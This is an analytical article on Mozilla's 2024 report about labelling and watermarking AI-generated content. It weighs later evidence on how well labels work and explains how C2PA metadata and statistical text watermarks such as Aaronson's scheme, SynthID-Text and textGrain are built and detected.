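# Mozilla's 2024 report on watermarking and labelling AI-generated content

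## What the report asked and how it graded the methods

*In Transparency We Trust?*, by Ramak Molavi Vasse'i and Gabriel Udoh, examines how well labels, watermarks and similar signals protect people from the harms of AI-generated content. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser, published it on 26 February 2024. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh sorted the main ways of signalling that AI made a text, image, recording or video into two groups. They graded the methods that people see or hear "low" and the methods that only software can read "fair", and concluded that neither group is enough by itself.

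Molavi Vasse'i led the research. According to her Mozilla author page, she was a senior researcher there and had led a 2023 study of how the people who build AI systems handle transparency in practice. Mozilla quoted her as saying of that study, "Transparency is not a goal, but a means to achieving trustworthy AI." She and Udoh applied the same view to the narrower subject of disclosing that content is synthetic.

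The report's timing had a lot to do with elections. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh counted more than 64 countries with national elections in 2024, home to nearly half of the world's population ("more than half" in the press release, Mozilla (2024)). In January somebody had imitated President Biden's voice to mislead voters in New Hampshire, as the technology news site SiliconANGLE recalled in *Mozilla research reveals AI-generated content labeling falls short* (2024). TikTok and YouTube already required creators to disclose AI-generated material, and Meta had just announced that it would label more AI-generated images.

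Lawmakers were also acting. China had a labelling rule, and a labelling bill was pending in the US Senate. EU negotiators had agreed a text of the AI Act that would require providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark their output in a machine-readable form. That duty was still a draft when Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh quoted it. It is now Article 50(2) of the Act, the subject of Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026). Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh worried that a weak rule, once in force, would block better ones for years, so they wanted to know beforehand whether disclosure would do what lawmakers expected.

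### Synthetic content and the harms on the list

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh define synthetic content as information generated by an algorithm rather than obtained by observing or experiencing the world. This includes AI-generated content. Because much content falls between human and machine work, they arrange content on a scale.

The report's scale starts with raw content, such as a hand drawing, an untouched photograph or a text that a person wrote unaided. Minimally edited content has had light help, such as a grammar check in Grammarly or a contrast adjustment to a photograph. In what the report calls ultra-processed content, software has changed the substance. Its examples are a face swap in Photoshop and a paraphrasing tool that rewrites whole paragraphs. The last stage is fully synthetic content, which AI produces from start to finish. The terms come from nutrition, as does the argument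 that light processing can improve food while heavy processing can make it unhealthy. The report is concerned with the two heavier stages, mainly where an audience expects facts. It regards synthetic content in games, films and obvious satire as typically harmless.

The scale is sensible, but it fits poorly with labels, which usually give a yes-or-no answer, so somebody has to decide at which stage the answer becomes "yes". A paraphrased essay and a face swap are at the same stage, though few people would think them equally dangerous.

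The report then lists seven groups of harm. The first is the loss of trust in media, illustrated by a fake picture of Donald Trump that his son reposted without the original note saying that AI had made it. The second is harassment and sexual abuse. In September 2023, over twenty girls in Spain, the youngest aged eleven, were sent AI-generated sexual pictures of themselves. The third is identity theft and security, which covers cloned voices and personalised phishing emails. The fourth is elections, with the example of a fake video in which Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, appeared to announce that he would not stand again in 2026. The fifth is psychological manipulation, such as emotional attachment to chatbots. The sixth is model collapse, the decline in quality when developers train AI models on the output of earlier ones. The last is the devaluation of human work, where the examples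 include lawsuits by novelists and by *The New York Times* against OpenAI.

The list of harms is so wide that no method was likely to do well against all of it, and this affects the grades. Disclosure directly addresses some of them. A voter who knows that the Hichilema video is fake has no reason to believe it, and a developer who can recognise AI output can keep it out of the training data. Disclosure does little about other harms. The Spanish girls suffered whether or not anyone believed the images were real. People who grow attached to a companion chatbot usually know that it is software. Labelling ChatGPT's answers would not settle the novelists' objection that OpenAI trained the model on their books.

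### The seven methods

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh sort disclosure methods by who or what can perceive them. Human-facing methods, "labels" for short, are the ones that people see or hear directly:

- **Visual labels** are words or icons on the content itself, such as the icon that Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, uses for AI-generated content.
- **Audio labels** are spoken notices or sounds, for example a voice on the phone that opens with "I am a chatbot".
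- **Descriptions and disclaimers** are written information around the content: captions, tags, bylines, or a notice before a video starts.

Machine-readable methods, or "marks", escape human senses, and only software can pick them up:

- **Metadata marks** are entries in a file alongside the content, such as the author, the date and the software.
- **Frequency marks** are signals that software hides in the low-frequency components of an image or recording, where editing does less damage.
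- **Cryptographic marks** are secret signals that, in principle, only the holder of a key can find, remove or change.
- **Statistical marks** are slight, deliberate patterns in the pixels, sounds or choice of words, which software can test for.

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh call all four marks "watermarking", but note that people use the word inconsistently. In the stricter sense, a watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, so metadata does not count.

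### How the fitness check works

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh took the name of their test, "fitness check", from the European Commission. *Why the Commission evaluates* describes a fitness check as an evaluation of several related laws or programmes that also looks at how they interact. The Commission's guidelines ask for evidence from a range of sources and for criteria of judgement that the evaluators set out in the design. They also recommend waiting until there are at least three years of reasonably full data on how a measure has worked. Disclosure rules for AI were far too new for that in February 2024. The Commission uses impact assessments for measures that do not exist yet, and Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh's work is closer to these in purpose, though it did not follow the formal procedure.

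Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh took their criteria from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Evaluators of development aid have used the OECD's criteria since 1991. Its *Evaluation Criteria* (2019) revised the original five and added a sixth, coherence. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh list all six but check only for effectiveness and "potentially" sustainability.

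| Criterion | The question it poses | Use in the fitness check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Is the measure doing the right things? | No separate treatment |
| Coherence | How well does it fit with other measures? | No separate treatment |
| Effectiveness | Is it achieving its objectives? | Labels and marks |
| Efficiency | How well does it use resources? | No separate treatment |
| Impact | What wider difference does it make? | Not by name |
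| Sustainability | Will the benefits last? | Labels only |

Choosing two of the OECD's six criteria is acceptable. The OECD warns against applying the criteria mechanically and allows evaluators to use them before a measure takes effect.

Mozilla's report judged a method's effectiveness by whether it would prevent, or at least control, the harms on the report's list, rather than by whether it would tell people that content is synthetic. The OECD separates these two questions more sharply. It uses "effectiveness" for results that evaluators can trace fairly closely to a measure, and "impact" for broader, longer-term consequences. A label that every viewer noticed and understood would completely succeed at informing people, but Mozilla could still rate it "low" if it didn't control the harms.

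The report then assesses each family of methods in a short prose argument, which ends with a gauge pointing to a one-word grade. Labels get a low grade, mainly because they depend on the audience's attention, are easy to remove and come too late for many victims. Marks get a "fair" because they resist tampering better than labels but need software to detect them, and good detectors are often missing.

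The report assesses labels on their effectiveness, their sustainability and the new problems they might create, but it assesses marks on their effectiveness, the danger of relying on technology alone, and the advantage of combining them with other measures. Only the assessment of labels considers whether they will keep working as AI changes, although people will also get better at removing marks. The new problems listed for labels, such as growing public distrust, would fall under "impact" in the OECD's criteria. Because the two assessments cover different things, the distance between "low" and "fair" is not a measurement.

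### What the grades can show

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh call their fitness check "a purely subjective tool" and present it as an invitation to look critically at regulation. They compared existing papers, reports and laws but ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that data were scarce in this fast-moving field.

The report gives no scoring rule and no threshold between one grade and the next. It also does not weight the seven groups of harm, although the OECD's definition of effectiveness requires evaluators to consider how important each objective is. The OECD criteria it cites do not supply a scoring rule either, since "the criteria are not a methodology", according to the OECD's *Purpose and use of the guidance*. Two other researchers with the same literature might well have given labels a "fair" for election videos and a "low" for sexual deepfakes, the realistic fakes that put a real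 person's face or body into pornography. The grades record the opinion of two specialists and are worth less than the reasons given for them, which a reader can check one by one.

The report gives only two grades, although Mozilla's press release made it sound as if there were seven. In it, Mozilla announced that researchers had evaluated seven methods, "none of which received a 'Good' appraisal". The report also doesn't list the grades on its scale, which may be why SiliconANGLE could report the lower of the two as "poor".

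The missing individual grades matter because the methods within a family differ so much. Metadata marks, which many platforms strip from files, share their "fair" with cryptographic marks, which the authors consider extremely difficult to remove or forge without leaving traces. Tables of advantages and drawbacks do cover each method separately, but they contain no ranking. (Readers of the web edition should also know that its table for descriptions and disclaimers is a copy of the one for audio labels; in the PDF edition Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh print the right one.)

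### Two claims behind the grades

The conclusion that no method is sufficient can mean that no technique reliably marks content by itself. A simple edit can defeat a label, metadata gets lost, detectors make mistakes, and a person with bad intentions may never apply a mark. The conclusion can also mean that disclosure itself is limited, and that the harms would not go away even if every synthetic image carried a reliable mark and every viewer understood it.

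Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh make both claims but put more weight on the one about harm. They write that the fitness check is "not a judgment on the quality of the methods themselves", because a method may be robust and still fail to reduce harm. When they assess labels, they give about a sentence each to removal, refusal by bad actors and mislabelling, and write more about victims whom a label cannot help, the distrust that labels might spread, and the burden on users who already have too much information.

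The report's technical chapter describes statistical marks as "robust, secure and reliable", which is generous, and is nearly as positive about cryptographic marks. That praise would suggest a higher grade than "fair" if the report were grading technique alone. Part of the shortfall is technical, since a mark is of little use without a working detector. But the report also objects that the focus on watermarks and detectors draws attention away from problems such as targeted political advertising, and better detectors would not meet that objection. Molavi Vasse'i was plainer when she told SiliconANGLE on the day of release that "transparency alone is not enough to reduce the harms of AI-generated content".

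The two claims need different evidence. Engineers can test the technical claim by attacking marks and counting how often a detector still finds them, and a better watermark could one day prove it wrong. The claim about harm depends on how people behave once they know that something is synthetic. It also depends on whether the person a label informs is the person who gets hurt, which was not so in the Spanish case.

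## Labels that people see or hear: why they were graded low

For a label to work, a creator or platform has to add it, and it has to stay attached when others copy the file. A viewer then has to notice it, read it correctly and act on it. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh found weaknesses at every one of these steps.

The report also lists some advantages of labels. They cost little and need no detection software. Every platform could use the same icon, which people would recognize at a glance, as they do the eye symbol for surveillance. Spoken notices suit chatbots that sound human. Written descriptions can give more detail, such as where the material came from or whether the people in it consented.

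### Who adds the label

People who want to deceive will leave the label off. Even honest creators may hesitate to add one, because an icon can cover part of a picture and a spoken notice interrupts a song. They may also get less attention, since studies cited in *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) suggest that people engage less with labelled posts.

Platforms can add labels themselves instead of relying on the creator, mostly by reading the metadata and other marks that AI tools leave in a file. To test how well this works, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make 17 photorealistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. On 21 September 2026 they uploaded the files to four platforms from an empty account, and checked for labels a day later. They also collected 10,722 public posts and checked how many of the AI labels on them were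 visible without opening the description.

| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Labels on public posts visible without a click |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 82% |
| All four | 36 of 59 | – |

The platforms failed to label 23 of the 59 uploads, although 15 of the 17 files carried signals that free tools could find. The test was easy because nobody had tried to hide anything. The platforms still did better than in a similar test earlier in 2026, when Alexios Mantzarlis of the publication Indicator found that YouTube labelled about half of the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. The two tests used different AI tools, so progress may explain only part of the difference.

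Ordinary posts did worse. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 of the public posts by hand, including 400 found with search words such as "war", "flood" and "trump". They identified 43 deepfakes among those 400, using the EU's broad definition of realistic synthetic content that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 of the 43 had a platform label. Forty-three is a small number, and the researchers counted only clear cases, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. But the deepfakes they found across the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

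The objection about bad actors is somewhat weaker now than in 2024, because creators add only about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok, and the platforms add most of the rest. Someone determined to deceive people can still remove the marks that the platforms look for, and labels remain scarce on the subjects where a fake could do the most damage.

### Copies and false labels

Anyone with simple editing software can crop an icon out of a picture or cut a spoken notice from a recording. A caption is even easier to lose, because it isn't included when somebody downloads the video. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh add that a notice at the end of a video comes too late for viewers who have already reacted or stopped watching.

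Platforms could help by attaching a record of their label to any file a user downloads, so that the next platform could restore the label. Of the four platforms in the 2026 audit, only TikTok did so consistently. A logo that the AI tool prints on the picture is more likely to survive, but it is easy to overlook. Rijsbosch and colleagues found some visible AI marking inside 31 of 141 posts that were AI-generated or 3D-rendered. In 14 of the 31, the only marking was a small Gemini sign in the bottom right corner.

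Labels can also be false. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh compare them to Creative Commons licences, which people sometimes attach to work they do not own. Somebody could similarly put an AI label on a genuine photograph to discredit it. Platforms also mislabel content by mistake. Meta hurriedly changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures, as Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) recount in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. First Draft's guide *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, which Mozilla's report draws on, recommends that whoever applies a label should have evidence for it, and suggests that viewers may need to know who applied it. TikTok and Instagram now show whether a label came from the creator or the platform.

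### Noticing the label and understanding it

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh compare labels to the health symbols on food packaging, which help only shoppers who understand them and care. They object that labels put the work on users who already have too much to read.

Some evidence suggests that people overlook labels. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each participant a single post with a small banner under the picture, and some said they missed the banner at first glance. In a crowded feed, more people would presumably miss it. A Canadian survey, The Dais' *Human or AI*, found that small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing. The only label that significantly reduced people's exposure to AI content filled the screen until they dismissed it, and no social media platform uses that design. People would find it hard to tolerate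 on every harmless AI video, so it could only suit a small class of dangerous content, which somebody would have to identify.

The report's other concern is that labels will lose their meaning once AI content is everywhere. It cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 60% of the data used to develop AI and analytics would be synthetic by 2024. This is weak support, because the forecast is about data for building software rather than content people see. The concern is still reasonable, since Wittenberg and colleagues point to earlier research in which labels had less effect the more often people saw them.

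Viewers who notice a label may still misunderstand it. For this, the report relies on a 2023 working paper by Ziv Epstein, Cathy Fang, Antonio Arechar and David Rand, which Eastwood described in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article. The researchers surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China, in four languages. They randomly assigned each person one of nine terms, such as "AI generated", "synthetic", "deepfake" or "edited", and asked whether it applied to each of 20 types of content described to them.

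People connected "deepfake" and "manipulated" mainly with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh quote this result as evidence that audiences misunderstand labels. They leave out the more encouraging finding that people matched "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely to AI-made content, with similar results across age, education and familiarity with AI. "Synthetic" and "not real" did not clearly suggest either AI or deception. The word for "artificial" suggested human involvement to Chinese speakers, but automation to English, Spanish and Portuguese speakers. The study therefore supports choosing label wording carefully and testing it in each language, but it is weak evidence against labels in general. It also tested only what the words mean to people who are paying attention to them.

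### What viewers believe afterwards

In February 2024, Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh had little experimental evidence on AI-made images. There is more now, and it mostly shows small effects.

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Every post contained an AI-made picture that journalists or fact-checkers had called misleading. Some participants saw the post without a label and others saw it with one of several labels. They said how likely they were to share it, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

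Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread. A drop of 0.2 would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to roughly its 42nd percentile.) The wording made some difference, since in the first experiment "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that gave the image's AI origin and warned that it "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.34.

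The plain "AI-generated" label, which is closest to what platforms use, hardly changed people's stated willingness to share. It fell by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. That is a poor result if the aim is to stop fakes from spreading.

Because every post was misleading, the experiments could not show whether labels help people judge claims better or just make them doubt any post that has one. To find out, Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people from the United States and the EU, showing each person 24 posts. Half the posts made true claims and half made false ones, and each set had equal numbers of AI-generated and other pictures. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all the AI pictures, and a third saw labels with deliberate mistakes. Participants said whether they believed each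 claim.

- **False claims with AI pictures:** labels helped a little. Participants rightly rejected the claim 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it had none. In other words, the label saved about one in six of those whom the post would otherwise have fooled.
- **True claims with AI pictures:** participants in the groups with labels believed these less often.
- **False claims with human-made pictures:** participants in the groups with labels believed these more often, although nothing about the posts had changed.
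- **True claims with human-made pictures:** labels made no significant difference.

The researchers also measured how well people told true claims from false ones. Their score is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts and F is the share of false claims they accept. The function z converts each share to a position on the normal curve, so a person who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. That drop is tiny and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the labels did not improve people's judgement. People seem to have taken a label as a sign that a claim was false and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. They did so in the group with wrong labels too, where they more often believed false claims with unlabelled AI pictures.

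Of the two side effects, lower belief in true posts with AI pictures deserves less weight. The researchers had to rewrite captions to get enough of these posts, and most news agencies do not yet illustrate their articles with realistic AI images. The lower belief is also partly reasonable, because a generated picture of a flood, unlike a photograph, isn't evidence that there was a flood, even if the caption is right.

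The extra trust in unlabelled falsehoods is more serious, because old photographs with misleading captions are still a common way to misinform people. It is also less certain, since Altay and Gilardi found no such effect when they tested labels on written headlines, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues note.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a larger survey, with a nationally representative sample of more than 3,800 people. It also found that labels made people think content was less accurate, but the labels had limited effects beyond that.

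These results support a low grade for labels as a defence against false belief, though for somewhat different reasons from the report's. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh feared that labels would spread distrust. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, distrust was limited to the labelled pictures, and the new danger was that people would trust unlabelled ones too much. The results offer little evidence about spoken notices, and the report notes that there is little research on them, so their low grade rests on argument alone.

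Even so, in the same survey, 75.7% of those who had seen the labels said they would like them on real platforms, and 13.5% were against them.

### AI origin and deception

Some critics think "AI-generated" is the wrong thing to tell people. Rand told Eastwood that "a lot of misleading content is not AI-generated", and much AI content misleads nobody. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) points out that a political image can deceive because somebody staged it, edited it by hand or took it out of context. A video that misleads nobody may have AI subtitles and an AI-corrected voice.

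Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, extend this into a case against visible labels. They argue that disinformation depends on intent to deceive, and that a label about origin shows neither intent nor accuracy. It also forces a yes-or-no answer on mixed work, such as an AI-generated picture that an artist then painted over by hand. In their view, labels stigmatize honest users of AI and make unlabelled lies seem more credible. They say people want to know what the AI did and who checked the result, which is their answer to the objection that the public wants to know about AI use. They would prefer a short written statement of both, along with teaching people to assess claims, but they concede that such statements cannot scale to billions of items.

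The philosopher Sarah Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, defends labels by arguing that the origin of a picture or text affects how much it can tell us. A camera responds to the light in front of it, so people have good reason to trust what looks like a photograph. Drawings can show anything, but they look like drawings, whereas AI pictures can show anything and still look like photographs. Text generators make mistakes that people seldom make, such as inventing plausible references, so readers need to check AI text for different things. Fisher accepts that in principle only plausible content needs a label, so a picture of the former British prime minister Liz Truss in a lettuce suit would need one but a picture of a lettuce with her face would not.

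Fisher makes the stronger case on whether viewers have an interest in knowing. A viewer who learns that a picture is synthetic knows that it doesn't record a real event, which is useful even if nobody meant to deceive. But she also expects labels to help audiences doubt the riskiest content while still trusting everything else. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, that trust extended to false claims with real photographs, which is the mistake that Germani and Spitale predict. A warning that content is misleading would avoid this confusion, but somebody would have to check the claim, which takes more work than adding an icon.

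### When the label informs the wrong person

Sexual deepfakes, like those of the Spanish girls, are the report's clearest example of harm that even a perfectly working label could fail to prevent. The girl in the picture already knows it is fake, and other people can still look at it and share it with "AI-generated" in the corner. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh write that by then the victim already feels objectified and helpless.

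A label can still help the woman pictured if a parent or an employer would otherwise believe the picture is real. But that mistaken belief is only a small part of the harm, and removing the picture would also address it. A platform might even treat the label as a reason to leave the picture up.

Pornographic deepfakes weigh heavily in any overall grade because they are so common. The report cites a security company's finding that 96% of the deepfakes online in 2019 were pornographic, though the share has probably changed since AI image tools became popular. If anything, labels on these pictures deserve a grade below "low".

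## Marks that machines read: why they were graded fair

Unlike a label, a machine-readable mark doesn't cover part of the picture or depend on a viewer's attention. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh expected such marks to help against identity theft and other security problems, but graded them only "fair", mainly because good detectors were lacking.

### Metadata and the C2PA standard

The simplest mark is a note that an AI tool writes into a file's metadata, giving the name of the program and the date. Any software that reads file properties can display the note, but anyone can edit or delete it.

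C2PA, the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, deals with the editing problem. The AI tool computes a short fingerprint of the content and adds it to the note, together with details such as the tool's name and the file's history. It then signs the note with a secret key. Checking software verifies the signature against the company's public certificate and computes the fingerprint again. The check fails if anyone has altered the note or the picture since signing. A valid signature shows that the company issued the note and that nobody has changed it, but it doesn't show that the picture depicts a real event.

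The signature doesn't help once the note has been removed. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says that the metadata can be removed or broken by things such as uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots. Checking software can't tell an AI picture that has lost its note from an old photograph that never had one, so missing C2PA data is not evidence either way. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan's *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that platforms could treat missing data as suspicious only if people also attached it to genuine content.

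Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh mistakenly classify C2PA as "cryptographic watermarking", when it is cryptographically signed metadata. The mistake matters because the report's praise of cryptographic marks only partly applies to C2PA data, which is hard to forge but easy to remove. Susser and colleagues call signatures and AI watermarks functional opposites, because a signature should break when somebody alters the content, while a watermark should survive the change.

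### Signals inside the content

The other three kinds of mark change the content itself.

- **Frequency marks:** software splits an image into coarse shapes and fine detail, or a recording into low and high frequencies, and slightly changes the low-frequency part. The detector splits the file in the same way and looks for the change. Ordinary compression mostly discards fine detail, so the mark often survives it, but heavy cropping or strong compression can destroy it.
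- **Cryptographic marks:** software hides a secret message in the content, and a detector needs the right key to find it. Edits that damage enough of the places where the message is hidden make it unreadable.
- **Statistical marks:** software nudges a large number of pixels, sounds or word choices towards a pattern. Each nudge is too small to notice, but a detector can add them up. The mark disappears when editing replaces too many of them.

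One watermark can belong to all three of these categories, because "frequency" describes where the signal is, "cryptographic" describes who can read it, and "statistical" describes how the detector recognises it. The report's example of a statistical mark depends on a cryptographic key. SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, hides a signal in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. It has no signature to verify, but the report classes it as cryptographic and says that it lets users add "digital signatures" to their pictures.

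The report's assessment of marks also contains the odd sentence "Current watermarking schemes are not designed for detection." Detection is the purpose of these schemes, and Susser and colleagues put it first among the three things an AI watermark must offer, ahead of unchanged quality and some resistance to removal. The report also mentions AudioSeal, which Meta designed to detect AI-generated speech. The sentence makes more sense as a complaint that companies kept their detectors to themselves, which was largely true. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) knew of only Google, Meta and Amazon having deployed hidden watermarks by September 2025, and of these only Amazon let the public check for them.

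Loose vocabulary is common in this field. Fábrega and colleagues examined 43 bills and laws and six other policy documents from the United States and the EU. Some of these used "watermark" only for hidden signals, while others included visible marks or metadata. Five bills used the word without defining it. A Vermont bill defined a watermark as embedded information that is reasonably difficult to remove. A Pennsylvania bill seemed to require a visible mark over 30% of the image, so a company could satisfy either bill without satisfying the other.

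Of the 14 bills that required a hidden disclosure, only two mentioned how anyone would detect it. Read literally, a mark that nobody could detect would satisfy the other 12. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh may have been careless with terms, but they saw the need for detectors more clearly than most of these lawmakers. They were too optimistic, though, about how well marks resist removal. Fábrega and colleagues conclude that people can fairly easily remove existing and foreseeable watermarks, by accident or on purpose.

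### How a text watermark works

Text is the hardest material to mark, because readers see every word. The report's example is a method that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised at OpenAI in 2022. Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh describe only the general idea, but Aaronson gave the formulas in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023).

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It gives every candidate token a probability and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's method leaves the probabilities alone and changes only the source of the randomness:

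1. A secret key and the preceding words give each candidate token i a number r_i between 0 and 1. The numbers look random, but anyone with the key can compute them again.
2. The model picks the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i), where p_i is the token's probability.
3. To check a text, a detector uses the key to compute r for each token in it, and adds up −ln(1 − r). It does not need the prompt or the model's probabilities.

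Suppose a model has written "The soup was hot and", and the next word is "spicy" with probability 0.6 or "salty" with probability 0.4. If the key yields 0.5 for "spicy" and 0.7 for "salty", the model compares 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 with 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41 and writes "salty". After other words the key yields different numbers, and with the same probabilities the model will choose "spicy" 60% of the time. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as a race in which each token, with probability p_i and key number r_i, runs a distance of −ln(r_i) at speed p_i, and the first to finish is chosen. Each token's chance of winning is exactly p_i, so the mark does not reduce the quality of the text.

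The winning tokens tend to have high values of r, which the detector checks for by adding up −ln(1 − r) over all the tokens. In unmarked text, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and this score has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. For 200 unmarked tokens, the expected sum is 200, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. Now suppose that every token was a choice between two equally likely words, and the model always took the one with the higher r. This raises the average score to 1.5 and the sum to about 300, which is seven standard deviations above the expected sum for unmarked text and very unlikely to occur by chance.

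Editing weakens the signal quickly. If rewriting destroys it in 70% of the 200 tokens, the remaining 60 contribute about 90 to the sum and the other 140 contribute about 140. The total is 230, only two standard deviations above normal, and about one unmarked text in 50 would score that high by luck. A detector that allows one false alarm in 1,000 needs a score of about 247, so it would miss most texts edited this heavily. Changing one word can also spoil several tokens' scores, because Aaronson computed each from a run of five tokens.

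Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of tokens and the random variation grows only with its square root. With 1,000 tokens and the same amount of rewriting, the sum would be almost five standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text.

The model also needs a real choice of words. Aaronson's example is "The ball rolls down the". The model is more than 99% sure that the next word is "hill", so it will write "hill" whatever the key is, and the token will score about 1, as it would in unmarked text. Aaronson proved that the length needed for a given level of confidence grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, a measure of how much choice the model has at each token. Text with half the entropy has to be four times as long. This is why facts, quotations and computer code are hard to mark. As OpenAI explains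 in its guide to provenance signals, the EU's Code of Practice does not require watermarks in code snippets or in outputs under 200 tokens, about 150 English words.

### Detectors that guess from style

Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh considered good detection the main condition for marks to work. Their chief example of bad detection was a tool that OpenAI launched in January 2023 and withdrew later that year. In OpenAI's own evaluation, it recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, a tool with those rates would flag 26 of them and 81 of the 900 human essays, so about three in four flags would be wrong. They also cited a study in which similar tools were more likely to flag the work of non-native English speakers.

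These are good reasons to distrust classifiers, but they don't apply to marks. OpenAI's classifier based its guesses on writing style, because ChatGPT's text had no mark to detect. The report treats classifiers as a way of reading machine-readable marks, and so counts their failures against detectors that do read marks.

Developers train language models to write like people, so Aaronson expected any given style detector to get worse as the models improved. Watermarks avoid this problem. A style detector's makers can measure its false alarms only on the writing they have collected, and it may wrongly flag other writers more often. A watermark detector's false-alarm rate follows from the arithmetic above, because a person who has never seen the key can match it only by luck, whatever their style or first language.

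In a test by Sander and colleagues at Meta, detectors set to allow one false alarm in 1,000 found Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, in 89% of 200-token answers. At those rates, a detector checking the same 1,000 essays would correctly flag 89 of the 100 written by AI and wrongly flag about one of the others, provided that all 100 AI essays had the mark and nobody had edited them.

### Marks in use in 2026

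Aaronson's method was a prototype when Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh wrote about it, and OpenAI never deployed it. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson says the company worried that customers would hate the idea and switch to a competitor. Fábrega and colleagues mention a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it marked its text. A company had reason to fear being the first to mark its text, but the EU now requires marks from all providers. OpenAI and Anthropic cite the AI Act as their reason for marking text.

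| Content | Mark | Who can check for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI images | C2PA and SynthID | Anyone |
| OpenAI audio | SynthID | Anyone |
| ChatGPT text in the EU | textGrain | Approved research and academic institutions |
| Files made by Claude | C2PA | Anyone |
| Claude text, worldwide | A version of SynthID-Text | Approved organisations, including media, regulators, researchers and schools |

OpenAI began putting C2PA data in its images in 2024 and added SynthID in May 2026. C2PA can record details such as the tool and the date, while SynthID holds less information but often survives a screenshot. The two checks are independent, and a sample result in OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, shows an image with valid C2PA data and no detectable SynthID. If the public checker finds neither, it reports no conclusion about where the image came from.

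Text watermarks came later. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of SynthID-Text, which belongs to the same family as Aaronson's method. Anthropic has since added it to many older models. OpenAI followed in October with its own method, textGrain, which business customers elsewhere can switch on.

Detectors find text watermarks less often in practice than ideal-case calculations suggest. OpenAI tested textGrain on answers to 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, allowing one false alarm in 100. The detector found the mark in 69.0% of the Spanish texts and 42.2% of the Romanian texts. OpenAI then strengthened the mark in languages where the detection rate was below 60%.

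textGrain did better in Meta's test, with 89% detection at a stricter threshold. That test used a small open model with settings that left it plenty of choice, which probably explains part of the gap. Speculative decoding may explain another part. In this common way of saving time, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model replaces those it rejects, and the replacements can lose the mark. With speculative decoding, detection fell to 67% for textGrain and 50% for SynthID-Text, while Meta's method, TextSeal2, kept 89%. The ranking should be treated with some caution because Meta was comparing its product with its competitors'. OpenAI's way of combining textGrain with speculative decoding reached 84%, but lost some speed.

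OpenAI also gave up some signal on purpose. In Aaronson's basic method, the key and the preceding words determine every word choice, so the same prompt can keep producing the same answer. textGrain uses the key to select one of several adjusted sets of probabilities, and the model then picks the next word at random according to that set. This keeps answers varied but loosens the link between the text and the key.

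Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, worked out how much this weakens detection when people edit the text. They consider a text of n tokens in which a fraction of about n^−p still carry the mark and the language model's uncertainty at each token is about n^−q. For very long texts and the best possible detector, Aaronson's mark is detectable if 2p + q < 1, and textGrain, in its basic form, only if p + q < 1/2. textGrain therefore tolerates less editing whenever q is above zero, that is, when the wording was fairly predictable.

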